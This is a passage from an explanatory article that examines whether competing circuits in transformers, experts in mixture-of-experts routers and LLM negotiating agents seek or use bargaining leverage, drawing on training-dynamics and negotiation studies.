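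An experimenter could use walls to separate the two. Since straight-line distance has its own effect, a maze could include a dead end right beside the cheese but walled off from it. Visiting the dead end would take extra steps and bring the agent no nearer to eating the cheese, but might make it choose the cheese at a later fork. In a second version of the maze, the experimenter could block the path to the corner so that the fork no longer offered a choice. An agent simply attracted by the sight of cheese would enter the dead end in both mazes. If the agent entered it only when the fork offered a choice, that would be evidence for the fourth condition. Mini and colleagues did not run this comparison, and the network's training gives little reason to expect that result. The cheese and the corner were always close together in training, so a detour that favoured one over the other would usually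 have wasted steps.

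## Two learned strategies competing inside one transformer

The maze study did not establish whether the circuits behind one goal weaken those behind another. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) came closer to an answer in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, which follows two strategies through the whole training of a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They found that the strategies compete but also share parts, and called this "coopetition", a term from game theory.

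One strategy, in-context learning, uses examples in the prompt. If a prompt pairs made-up words with their meanings, a language model can use those pairs to translate a sentence, with no change to its weights. The other strategy, in-weights learning, uses what training has stored in the weights, as when a model names the capital of France even though the prompt doesn't contain the answer.

### A task with two solutions

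Singh and colleagues trained their transformer on drawings of handwritten characters. Each training sequence contained two labelled drawings, then a third whose label the network had to supply. One of the labelled drawings always showed the same character as the third, so the network could find the match and copy its label. It could also memorise the labels, because each of the 12,800 characters kept the same label throughout training.

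Both strategies give the right answer on such sequences, so the researchers needed test prompts on which the two would give different answers. Suppose characters A, B and C had the labels 24, 25 and 26 in training, and the network must now label a new drawing of A.

| Labelled drawings in the prompt | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|
| A is 0, B is 1 | Answering 0 takes in-context learning, because the labels are new |
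| B is 25, C is 26 | Answering 24 takes in-weights learning, because the prompt doesn't contain 24 |
| B is 24, C is 26 | Answering 24 takes some memory of A's label, but the prompt narrows the choice to two |
| A is 25, B is 24 | Answering 25 means in-context learning dominates, and answering 24 means memory does |

In-context learning appeared early and at first dominated the network's answers. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, the network showed signs of both strategies, and its answers to the last kind of prompt shifted from 25 to 24. In-context learning then disappeared.

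In-context learning gave way to a hybrid strategy that Singh and colleagues call context-constrained in-weights learning. The network had learned which label goes with which character but, unlike in ordinary in-weights learning, could use that knowledge only to choose among labels in the prompt. It almost never produced the right label when the prompt didn't include it, even after much longer training. When the right label was in the prompt but beside the wrong drawing, the network favored it over the other label 98.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

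### The shared layer

The network had two layers of attention heads, units that copy information from earlier positions in a sequence to later ones. For in-context learning, heads in the first layer added information about each drawing to the label right after it. Heads in the second layer then found the label whose drawing resembled the new one and copied that label to the output.

Under the hybrid strategy, the first-layer heads attend to the label and ignore the drawing beside it. Singh and colleagues suspect that these heads retrieve stored information about what a typical drawing with that label looks like, though they could not verify this directly. This would explain why the second layer can keep matching the new drawing against whatever information each label carries.

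To check that the second layer stayed the same, they saved copies of the network throughout training and swapped layers between them. They first gave every copy the second layer from the end of training, when in-context learning had long since disappeared. Except for those from very early in training, the copies behaved almost as they had before, including the ones that relied on in-context learning. When they instead gave later copies the first layer from an earlier copy, the later copies behaved like the earlier one. The switch between strategies therefore took place in the first layer.

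This sharing helps explain why in-context learning appeared at all. The researchers trained a new network on sequences that reshuffled the labels each time, so only in-context learning could work. The network made little progress for a long time. When they gave it the second layer from the end of the original run and held that layer fixed, it learned quickly. In-context learning was therefore easier to acquire when another strategy was also available.

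That second layer might have helped only because it had once been used for in-context learning. To rule this out, they took second layers from a network trained only on sequences that the hybrid could solve and in-context learning could not. Layers taken after roughly 10 million to 32 million training sequences still helped a new network learn in context. Earlier and later ones did not, presumably because the earlier ones were too undeveloped and the later ones too specialised.

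The hybrid helped in-context learning but gained little from it. When the researchers blocked in-context learning by stopping first-layer heads from looking at the previous position, the hybrid developed on nearly its usual schedule. A fully developed hybrid, however, prevented in-context learning. A network that had mastered the hybrid before training switched to the ordinary sequences never acquired in-context learning, whereas one switched early acquired it for a while.

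### A model with four vectors

Singh and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a model with no transformer in it. Gradient descent adjusts four lists of numbers, a, b, c and d, towards target values a\*, b\*, c\* and d\*. In-context learning needs a, b and c, and the hybrid needs d, b and c, so b and c stand for the shared second layer. The quantity to minimise is

Loss = (E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α‖a‖²‖d‖²

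where

E₁ = ‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² and E₂ = ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖²

E₁ is the error of in-context learning, and E₂ is the error of the hybrid. The symbol ⊗ multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of the next, so an error reaches zero only when all the pieces of that strategy fit together. The bars denote the size of a list. Multiplying the two errors lets either strategy lower the loss on its own.

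The constant μ, set at 0.1, favours the hybrid in the long run. Perfecting the hybrid brings the first term to zero, while perfecting in-context learning still leaves 0.1 × E₂. The last term, with α also at 0.1, penalises the network for having both a and d, since a first-layer head can't fully attend to both a label and the drawing before it. The hybrid is slower to learn because d has 160 entries, while the other lists have 20 each.

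The slopes of the loss show where the help and the rivalry come from. Gradient descent moves a and d against these slopes:

- for a: E₂ × (slope of E₁) + 2α‖d‖²a
- for d: (E₁ + μ) × (slope of E₂) + 2α‖a‖²d

Each strategy's learning signal is multiplied by the error that the other leaves. If both errors start at 1, the multiplier for d starts at 1.1 and drops to 0.1 once in-context learning is perfect, so the hybrid then learns much more slowly but does not stop. As E₂ approaches zero, the signal that maintains a vanishes and the penalty shrinks a towards zero, so in-context learning fades. The strategies help each other through b and c, because any progress on them for one strategy makes the other's remaining piece easier to learn.

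The researchers built the competition into this model, so it can't prove that the transformer works the same way, but it did suggest a successful experiment. When μ is zero, the faster strategy wins and persists. In-context learning was at a disadvantage in the original task because it had to match two different drawings of a character, while the hybrid matched a drawing to a fixed label. Singh and colleagues removed this disadvantage by making the matching drawing in the prompt identical to the new one. In-context learning then persisted, and it showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer either.

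### Competing for error

Circuits therefore compete here only in the sense that some reduce the training error faster than others, which leaves less error for the others to learn from. With the usual training objective for such tasks, the push to raise the right answer's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives that answer. The push is 0.5 when p is 0.5, but once one circuit has brought p to 0.99, the push is only 0.01 for every circuit, including those that contributed nothing.

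*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes this effect in a network that sorts points into two classes. When a small shift in the data let the network separate the classes by horizontal position alone, it ignored vertical position, which was also informative, even after longer training.

*Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. Many recent language models combine attention layers, which can access any earlier word, with recurrent layers, which need less computation because they compress the past into a summary of fixed size. Shen and colleagues trained small networks with two layers of each kind to repeat a five-digit number after a gap of 64 or 8,192 spaces. Either kind could learn to retrieve the number, but the recurrent layers learned faster and ended up doing the retrieval.

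The researchers then froze the recurrent layers partway through training, so those layers kept working but stopped learning. The attention layers' contribution to retrieval rose sharply. Their gradients, which measure how strongly training pushes on their weights, gradually grew to about ten times the size of those in a network with no frozen layers. Under the error account, this rise should be gradual, because the two networks are identical at the moment of freezing and their errors diverge only afterwards.

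Whether the change lasted depended on when the freeze began. All the recurrent layers resumed learning at step 500. After that, the attention layers extended their lead if the freeze had begun before about step 125, but lost ground again if it had begun later.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, tested whether the faster strategy wins by changing the strategies' speeds. Their transformer predicted sequences from a fixed set of random processes. With fewer than about 94 processes in the set, it began to memorise them, and with more it learned a general method that also worked on new processes. Slowing only the general method's circuit roughly doubled this threshold. Speeding up memorisation, by giving the transformer the identity of the process behind each sequence, raised the threshold about tenfold.

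They explain the sharp threshold by treating the network's prediction as a weighted average of two circuits' predictions, with weights θ and 1 − θ. Training raises the weight of whichever circuit predicts better, and each circuit's learning signal is multiplied by its weight. At θ = 0.9, the leading circuit's multiplier is nine times the other's. A circuit with a small early lead can therefore come to dominate the prediction even if the other would eventually have predicted better.

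How long such a lead lasts probably depends on the amount of training. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) combined full attention with layers that see only a limited stretch of recent text. When that stretch was long, the full-attention layers were slow to learn long-range retrieval, apparently because the other layers already handled most of the useful context. With enough training, they nearly caught up. Qiao and colleagues trained on at least 100 words or word fragments per weight, while Shen and colleagues trained their language models on about 23. Some of the advantages that lasted in Shen and colleagues' models might therefore also have shrunk with more training.

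Rival circuits may not explain why in-context learning comes and goes. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, found the same rise and fall in kernel machines, which compare examples using a fixed measure of similarity and cannot form circuits. As the amount of training data grew, these models first learned a simple approximation that worked on new tasks, then added finer detail that fitted only the training tasks. So a strategy's rise and fall is poor evidence of competition on its own. The case for competition in the drawing task rests on the experiments that swapped layers and blocked heads, parts that kernel machines do not have.

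### Could a circuit have a fallback?

One could define a circuit's fallback as how well it would do without its rival. By that measure, the hybrid had a good fallback, since it developed almost normally when the researchers blocked in-context learning. In-context learning had a poor one, since it made little progress on sequences where the hybrid was useless. The hybrid also ended up in control, so the result looks like a bargain in which the side with the better fallback got better terms.

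In bargaining, a party's fallback is separate from what it brings to the deal. A worker's offer from another employer can improve while her work for her present one stays the same. A circuit's only "fallback" is the computation it already contributes, so a better fallback just means that it reduces the error more. A circuit also cannot withhold that computation. The second layer served in-context learning whether or not this helped the hybrid.

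Circuits therefore meet at most one of the four conditions for seeking leverage, that of having separate stakes. It is also hard to see how a circuit could accept a disadvantage now for a better position later, because gradient descent updates don't take later benefits into account. If a circuit became less accurate to hold back a rival, the error would rise and the next updates would tend to reverse the change.

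In the drawing experiment, the hybrid briefly got worse as in-context learning formed, then improved again. Singh and colleagues do not fully understand this dip, but their four-vector model has one too. In that model, the penalty for having both a and d is enough to cause the dip, and nothing plans ahead, so a dip like this can occur without sabotage.

The blocked-heads experiment also resembles the earlier proposal to freeze the sweets shard. If the hybrid had been giving up accuracy to suppress in-context learning, it should have developed faster once there was nothing to suppress, but its progress hardly changed. Singh and colleagues ran the experiment for another reason and compared only accuracy, so they could have missed a small effect.

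A head start would still benefit any part that could arrange one. In the experiments by Shen and colleagues, freezing the recurrent layers early enough gave the attention layers a lead that lasted after the recurrent layers resumed learning. The researchers chose what to freeze and when, and the attention layers had no control over either.

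## Experts and the router in mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a head start can grow by itself because a component called the router decides which parts of the network, called experts, to use. Many large language models have this design because it lets them store far more weights than they use at any one moment. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion of them on each token, which is a word or word fragment. The experts compete for tokens, which are easy to count, and their competition is more visible than that between the circuits in the drawing task.

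### One layer, step by step

Each mixture-of-experts layer contains a router and a set of small networks called experts. Each token reaches the layer as a list of numbers.

1. The router multiplies the list by a separate set of weights for each expert, which gives every expert a score.
2. It keeps the few highest scores and drops the rest. Qwen3-30B-A3B keeps 8 out of 128.
3. Softmax turns the scores it kept into mixing weights that add up to 1.
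4. The chosen experts process the token, and the layer outputs the weighted average of their results.

Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the router keeps the two with the highest scores, so the other two don't run. Softmax over the two remaining scores gives the first expert a weight of 0.73 and the second 0.27. If the first outputs 10 and the second 20, the layer outputs 12.7.

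Training follows the same division. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, work out how the error on a token changes with each expert's score. For a chosen expert j, the slope is

mixing weight of j × (slope of the error with respect to the layer's output) · (output of j − output of the layer)

It is zero for every other expert. If a higher output would have reduced the error in the example, training raises the second expert's score, because 20 is above 12.7, and lowers the first expert's. The scores of the third and fourth don't change, even if one of them would have produced exactly the right number.

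### How a small lead grows

Without some correction, routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026) attributes this to feedback during training. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) found that each token changes the router's weights for a chosen expert and that expert's own input weights along the same direction, the direction of the token itself. Both sets of weights therefore come to match the tokens that the expert has already processed. When the imbalance is severe enough, the layer relies on a handful of experts and the rest are wasted, which engineers call collapse.

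Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, reduces the loop to two experts with scores r₁ and r₂. At each step the router picks one of them at random, with softmax probabilities, and then updates both scores:

new rᵢ = rᵢ + η(a·cᵢ − γrᵢ + bᵢ)

Here cᵢ is 1 if the router chose expert i and 0 otherwise. The number a is the reinforcement for being chosen, γ is the rate at which scores decay, bᵢ is any outside advantage, and η is a small step size. Only the gap between the scores, y = r₁ − r₂, affects the routing. On average it changes at the rate

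dy/dt = a·tanh(y/2T) − γy + h

where h = b₁ − b₂ and T is the softmax temperature, which makes choices more random when it is high. The term tanh(y/2T) is exactly the first expert's share of the tokens minus the second's.

Suppose a = 3, γ and T are both 1, neither expert has an outside advantage, and the first begins 0.1 ahead.

| First expert's lead (y) | Its share of tokens | Reinforcement | Decay | Net change |
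|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | +0.15 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| 1 | 73% | +1.39 | −1.00 | +0.39 |
| 2 | 88% | +2.28 | −2.00 | +0.28 |
| 2.58 | 93% | +2.58 | −2.58 | 0 |
| 3 | 95% | +2.72 | −3.00 | −0.28 |

The lead grows until the first expert takes 93% of the tokens, although the two experts differ only by the initial 0.1. If a were 1.5, the first row would have a reinforcement of 0.075 against a decay of 0.1, and the lead would die away. The load evens out when a is below 2γT, and an even split is unstable when a is above it. With N experts, an even split becomes unstable when a exceeds NγT.

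Kiselev's rule rewards an expert simply for being chosen. In a real layer, however, a chosen expert's score falls if its output makes the mixture worse, as the slope above shows. The equations therefore show what the loop does when being chosen helps an expert on balance, but not how often that happens.

### Sudden collapse and slow recovery

The same equations can produce abrupt changes. Suppose the first expert holds its 93% of the load and a change in the data begins to favour the second. With a = 3, the first keeps its lead until the second's outside advantage exceeds about 0.42. The first expert's stable position then disappears, and most of the load shifts to the second. Removing the advantage doesn't reverse the shift, because the first expert would now need an outside advantage of more than about 0.42 to regain its lead. This dependence on history is called hysteresis, and Kiselev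 reproduced it in simulations that routed tokens in batches.

Kiselev also trained small networks with two experts to classify handwritten digits. As he increased a built-in bias towards one expert, the load became more uneven and accuracy fell. A penalty on uneven use reduced both effects. These networks sent each image to a single expert, and Kiselev warns that this can make recovery from imbalance much harder than the smooth equations suggest, because the router can reach a state where it almost never uses the other expert.

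Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, explain why recovery is slow even when the neglected expert has become the better one. With two experts, the probability p of choosing the neglected one grows at the rate

dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)² × (its advantage)

For the same advantage, an expert's probability p grows about 640 times more slowly at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.5. One factor of p in this rate arises because a rarely used expert has little effect on the error, so training barely changes its score. The other arises because changing the score barely moves a probability near zero. If the advantage stays constant, reaching p = 0.5 takes about 90 times as long from p = 0.0001 as from p = 0.01.

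With three or more experts, recovery can be much faster. An expert with a low probability can recover without any average advantage if the router relies most on the worst-performing of the other experts. When that effect is steady, recovery from 0.01% takes less than twice as long as recovery from 1%. In a simplified model where the experts also learn and share one target, Xu and colleagues proved that every expert ends with a positive probability. Collapse in that model is temporary, but it can last a long time, and the final probability may be small.

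They then tested recovery in a small transformer with eight experts per layer and no balancing. They pushed one expert's average probability down to between 0.5% and 4% and waited for it to return to 5%. In a second copy, they equalized the training signals that the suppressed expert and a dominant one received from one category of news text. Recovery within the 1,024 training steps took 44 steps longer on average, from a baseline of 796, and 59 steps longer when each expert could accept only a limited number of tokens. The effect is modest, but it links part of the recovery to differences in the signals that the two experts' scores received from particular inputs.

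### Keeping the load even

The older remedy for collapse adds a penalty to the training error:

balancing loss = α × N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i received, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gave it, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With four experts and an even load, each product fᵢPᵢ is 1/4 × 1/4, so the loss is α × 4 × 4/16 = α. If one expert receives every token with probability 1, the loss is 4α. Shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, with matching probabilities, give 1.2α. Training can't adjust f smoothly because it is calculated from a count of tokens, so it lowers the loss by adjusting P, which moves probability away from the experts with the highest counts.

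The penalty has side effects. Ahrac and colleagues point out that it changes the router's weights for every expert on every token, including experts the router did not choose. They trained two billion-weight models that differed only in how they balanced the load. The penalty made the router's weights for different experts nearly three times more similar, which blurs the distinctions that routing depends on.

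Most recent open models instead use a bias, sometimes with a small balancing loss as well. The router adds a bias bᵢ to each expert's score when it picks the top few, but leaves it out of the mixing weights. After each training step, the balancing rule lowers the bias by a fixed amount, often 0.001, for every expert that received more than an equal share of tokens, and raises it by the same amount for every expert that received less. If a router scores one expert 0.1 above another on every token, the gap between their biases can grow by at most 0.002 per step, so cancelling the preference takes at least 50 steps.

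Overload can also have a cause other than the feedback loop. Hernanz compared two optimizers, the algorithms that turn slopes into weight changes. He expected one of them, Muon, to weaken the loop because it changes an expert's weights by the same amount however many tokens the expert receives. But balancing became harder in the first mixture-of-experts layer, where the busiest expert received four to seven times its fair share of tokens early in training. The tokens reaching that layer had a large component in common, so the router tended to send them to the same experts. When Hernanz subtracted the average token from the router's input, the overload disappeared and the error hardly changed. An observer who saw only the loads could easily have mistaken the overload for one expert gaining on the others.

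### Routing as a congestion game

Game theory does enter the study of routing, though with different players. Mouzouni (2026), in *Three Phases of Expert Routing*, treats it as a congestion game, the kind of model that economists use for drivers choosing between roads. The tokens are the players and the experts are the places they go. A token that goes to expert i pays a cost of

−qᵢ + γμᵢ

where qᵢ is the expert's quality, μᵢ is the share of tokens already going there, and γ now measures how much crowding matters. Suppose two experts have qualities of 2 and 1, and γ = 2. If every token simply takes the cheaper option, the load settles with 75% at the better expert, where both cost −0.5. Raising γ to 10 brings that share down to 55%. Mouzouni's full model also adds some randomness to the choices.

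Mouzouni fitted γ at 20 points in the training of the OLMoE model. γ rose from about 14 to a peak of 36 to 39, then fell to 8.5 by the end. He concludes that routing mainly favors balance early in training, and later gives up some balance to send tokens to better-suited experts. A second model, with fewer measurements, showed a similar rise and a smaller fall.

The game adds little predictive accuracy. For a well-balanced model, it reduces to a softmax with an adjustable temperature, and their average errors on new text were almost equal, at 0.199 and 0.200. Mouzouni also estimated each expert's quality from the router's own scores, so at any single point in training the game redescribes the routing rather than explaining it. He argues that changes over time are more informative, because he measured quality the same way throughout, and three other estimates of quality gave the same rise and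 fall.

This game gives no evidence that experts bargain for leverage, because the experts in it make no choices. Each has a quality and a level of crowding, as a road does. The tokens don't literally choose either, since the router assigns them.

### What experts specialise in

Researchers have disagreed about whether experts divide up subjects, with one handling medicine and another law, as they might if they were rivals with territories. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that routing only reflects how the network represents its input. The router does little more than multiply and add, so tokens with similar representations go to similar experts. In the deeper layers, prompts on unrelated subjects sometimes used nearly identical sets of experts.

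Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found in *RouterInterp* that a typical expert handles a collection of narrow, mostly unrelated patterns. For each expert, they took the 20 text features that best predicted when the router would select that expert and grouped them by meaning. An expert with a single subject would have all 20 in one group, and random features would fall into about 17 groups. The experts averaged about 11 groups in both models tested. The balancing loss may contribute to this. If a training batch covers only a few subjects, spreading its tokens over all the experts means splitting each subject among several of them.

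Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, reconcile much of this by looking at the individual neurons inside experts. In six models, they selected the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most to each kind of text. Two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15–24%. The neurons specific to one kind of text were spread over many experts but concentrated in some of them, and the router tended to send that kind of text to those experts. An expert can therefore specialise partly in mathematics and still do much else, which makes it hard to treat as a party with interests of its own.

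Even use of the experts is little evidence of whether they specialise. A router that assigned tokens at random would balance the load perfectly, but its experts would have no reason to differ. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Routing in Gradient Space*, measured the extent to which each expert's training signal came from a single task. Balancing losses evened out the load but barely changed this measure. Their method, which groups examples that push the weights in similar directions, raised the measure and improved accuracy by 1.1 percentage points over training on the tasks alone. *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026) reports that pressure towards even use sometimes made training fail more often, even on artificial data whose true components were equally common.

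### Could an expert improve its position?

Experts arguably meet the first of the four conditions for seeking leverage, separate stakes, if we count tokens as their stakes. They don't meet the other three. An expert that isn't picked for a token produces no output for it and gets no training signal from it, so all experts have the same fallback, and none can improve its own or worsen another's. If the router never picks an expert, the task gives that expert's weights no training signal, and the balancing loss reaches the router's weights for that expert but not the expert itself. Hernanz describes a model with 60 billion weights in which little-used experts in the lowest layers shrank until disabling them barely changed the model's output.

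When an expert receives too few tokens, the balancing rule raises its bias, which makes the router more likely to choose it. This is the closest an expert comes to a better bargaining position, but the rule would raise the bias just as much if the expert's weights were random numbers. Agents that compete for work can change what they offer, whereas an expert cannot do so itself.

One could object that leverage-seeking doesn't need a plan. Natural selection has given some plants chemicals that poison their neighbours, though no plant intends this. Training might likewise favour properties that keep an expert selected, including some that hinder other experts. The joint changes to router and expert that Ahrac and colleagues describe do fit each expert to the tokens it already gets, and later layers presumably adapt to its output too.

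A router can also keep sending tokens to established experts when others would handle them better. Yoon and colleagues took correct solutions to hard mathematics problems and, for each token, compared the router's choice in the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B with 32 alternative sets of experts. On the 7% of tokens that were hardest for the alternatives, the router's choice was the best of the 33 only 0.8% of the time, compared with about 3% by chance. The best alternative raised the probability of the correct next token from 40% to 61% on average. Some of that gain comes from selecting the best alternative after seeing the results, but retraining only the last layer's router also changed how often two models solved competition problems.

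Established experts keep their tokens because training never tries sending those tokens to other experts, and this protects an established expert whatever its properties. Training would also tend to remove a property that reduced accuracy now but brought the expert more tokens later, just as it would tend to remove a circuit that held back a rival circuit. Natural selection differs because a plant that poisons its neighbours leaves more offspring, whereas training doesn't copy successful experts.

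The objection has more force when a model learns from text it has written. While a model reads a fixed text, an expert's output affects only later layers, so it can't influence the router in its own layer. When the model writes, the experts help to determine the next word, which then passes through every router. An expert could in principle tilt the text towards words that the router sends to it. Loads can become uneven in this kind of training, and Hernanz notes that the developers of MiMo-V2.6 froze its router during reinforcement learning after one expert reached 16 times its fair share. The imbalance could have many causes, and reinforcement learning would favour tilting the text in this way only if the resulting answers earned more reward. Better evidence for the objection would be an expert that kept tilting the text towards its own tokens even when doing so lowered the reward.

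## Negotiating agents given a strong or weak fallback

A language-model agent, unlike an expert or a circuit, can refuse a deal and can easily have stakes of its own. It is less clear whether the terms it gets depend on its fallback. Several researchers have tested this by putting agents in strong or weak bargaining positions.

### A house sale with six balances of power

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, had language models haggle over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer could pay up to $235,000, but neither knew the other's limit. Each of four small OpenAI models played both sides in 100 negotiations. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled on the seller's minimum of $225,000, o4-mini on $226,300 and GPT-4.1-nano on $228,500. People in an earlier study with the same set-up typically settled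 on $230,000.

The researchers then rewrote the prompts to make one or both sides strong or weak. A strong seller was in no hurry and had already had a visit from a serious buyer, while a weak one wanted to sell at any cost during a recession. A strong buyer was looking for an investment and had several similar houses to choose from. A weak buyer had young children, an impatient wife and no other leads. In four of the six scenarios, only one side's position changed. These were the median prices, in thousands of dollars:

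| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 232.5 | 232.5 | 230.0 | 233.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 233.8 |

If the models had used their leverage, strong sellers would have got more than weak ones, and strong buyers would have paid less. When the prompts included details of the house and of recent sales nearby, only GPT-4.1-mini showed either effect, with strong buyers paying less than weak ones. With o4-mini, the weak seller got almost $9,000 more than the strong one. Without those details, GPT-4.1-mini settled on $225,000 in every scenario, while GPT-4.1-nano charged the weak buyer $4,000 more than the strong one.

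To study how each side conceded, Shah and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to its successive offers:

offer at turn x = d + b × tanh(ax − c)

Here d is the middle of the curve, b is half the distance the offers travel, a is how quickly they move, and c sets when they move fastest. The researchers call d the anchor. To measure the peak speed of concession, they put a and b on a scale from 0 to 1 and multiply them. Their measure of rigidity is 1 − 1.32/(|a|T), where T is the total number of turns and 1.32/|a| is the number of turns between the curve's two sharpest bends. In a six-turn negotiation, the bends are 1.32 turns apart and rigidity is 0.78 if a = 1, while the bends are 4.4 turns apart and rigidity is 0.27 if a = 0.3.

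The anchors stayed near the ends of the possible price range whichever side was strong. Models often conceded faster when they were strong than when they were weak. As a buyer, o4-mini reached its highest peak concession speed, about 0.58, in the scenario that gave it the advantage. GPT-4.1-nano was the only model that was more rigid when strong (0.71) than when weak (0.54). When the prompts left out the details of the house, it became less rigid when strong (0.24) than when weak (0.74).

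The anchors are harder to interpret than the prices. Shah and colleagues treat them as opening offers, but human buyers had a higher typical anchor ($230,500) than human sellers ($229,500), and buyers would normally open lower than sellers. An extreme opening isn't always a mistake. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), o3 opened at about three times its own cost when selling, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. Gemini-2.5-Pro conceded little as a seller and kept 72.6% of the gains, but it had the lowest deal rate of any seller, at 91.7%.

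A larger problem is that the prompts describe a fallback without giving it a value. Both price limits stay the same in every scenario, and the strong seller's other buyer hasn't named a price. Having several similar houses to choose from at about the same price makes a buyer's fallback safer than having one, but not much better. Under the outside-option principle, some alternatives should also leave the price unchanged. Time pressure should still have mattered, but every scenario with a strong fallback also had low time pressure, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

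The results show that four small models from 2024 and 2025 mostly ignored or misused descriptions of their own bargaining strength. Shah and colleagues also conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but a test of four small models isn't enough to establish that.

### Knowing what the other side wants

An agent might ignore its leverage because it doesn't understand the situation or because it can't turn what it understands into better offers. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations, though it varied information instead of fallbacks. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car, settling ten terms such as the price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Each copy had private weights for the terms. In some negotiations, the buyer, the seller or both also received a ranked list of the other's priorities.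 A score of 0 means that the deal is no better for the agent than walking away, and a score of 1 means that it is the agent's ideal contract.

| Who had the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. There is no sign that it helped the seller, who did worse by 0.044, though that drop is less than twice its standard error and could be chance.

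The agents had understood the lists. By the middle of the negotiation, more than 70% of the preferences that informed buyers attributed to the seller in their written reasoning were correct and among the seller's five most important. But when an agent moved its offer towards what it believed the other side wanted, it usually gained nothing on its own priorities in return. Sellers often gave up the car model or interior they preferred, yet on average the final price was within $1,000 of the price when the buyer gave way instead. The final price depended much more on the first price proposed than on how much either side cared about price.

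Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to write down, before every offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in return. When both sides knew each other's priorities, this requirement raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20% and made the deals no more efficient. The agents could apparently state a trade but had difficulty making each concession depend on what the other side did over several turns.

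This helps explain the house sale, since an agent could know it had the stronger position and still fail to ask for more. But it doesn't test fallbacks directly, because each side's fallback was worth only as much as the worst contract it could have signed, and almost any deal beat that. The reliance on opening numbers isn't limited to small models. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports strong anchoring effects in leading models of the time, which also settled into different strategies instead of converging on one.

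### Refusing deals worse than the fallback

A negotiator with a fallback can at least refuse any deal worse than it. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues tested pairs of agents that had to divide a set of items that they valued differently. Each agent had an explicit fallback, and the value of a deal shrank with every round, which penalized holding out. The researchers treated the choice of a model as a move in a larger game and looked for combinations of choices in which no player would gain by switching models.

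Of the nine model variants tested, o3-mini and GPT-4o offered the best balance of total value and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A simple, rigid strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in Gemini and Claude models. More strategic guidance in the prompt reduced blatant mistakes, which suggests that some early failures came from a lack of information about how to play.

Newer models rarely accept deals that are worse for them than no deal. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over the quantity of a product and the payment for it, and only the buyer knew the likely demand. Each side's fallback was no deal and no profit, so a contract that lost it money was worse than its fallback. The weakest group of models accepted such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations,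 the middle group in 0.6% and the strongest in none.

A voting experiment by Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, shows what refusal can and can't achieve. Qwen3-Next-80B played three representatives, each told to get as much as possible for its own group. One asked for a plan, another put a single plan to the vote, and all three had to approve it or every group would receive its fallback. One game had these payoffs:

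| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The requesting group's representative voted no, because 33 is less than 42. Over the final experiment's 120 votes, the representative at risk vetoed all 83 offers that would have left its group with fewer points, and the 37 offers that helped everyone all passed. This perfect record partly reflects how Ali chose the model, which had to reject every losing offer in a screening test to qualify. The voters also saw their own payoff from the offer next to their fallback.

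The proposers were much worse at taking other groups' fallbacks into account. They had the full payoff table and knew they needed three votes, yet only 6 of their 60 offers passed. When Ali also showed them how many groups would gain from each plan, 31 passed. Picking a plan at random would have done about as well, since two of the four plans helped everyone.

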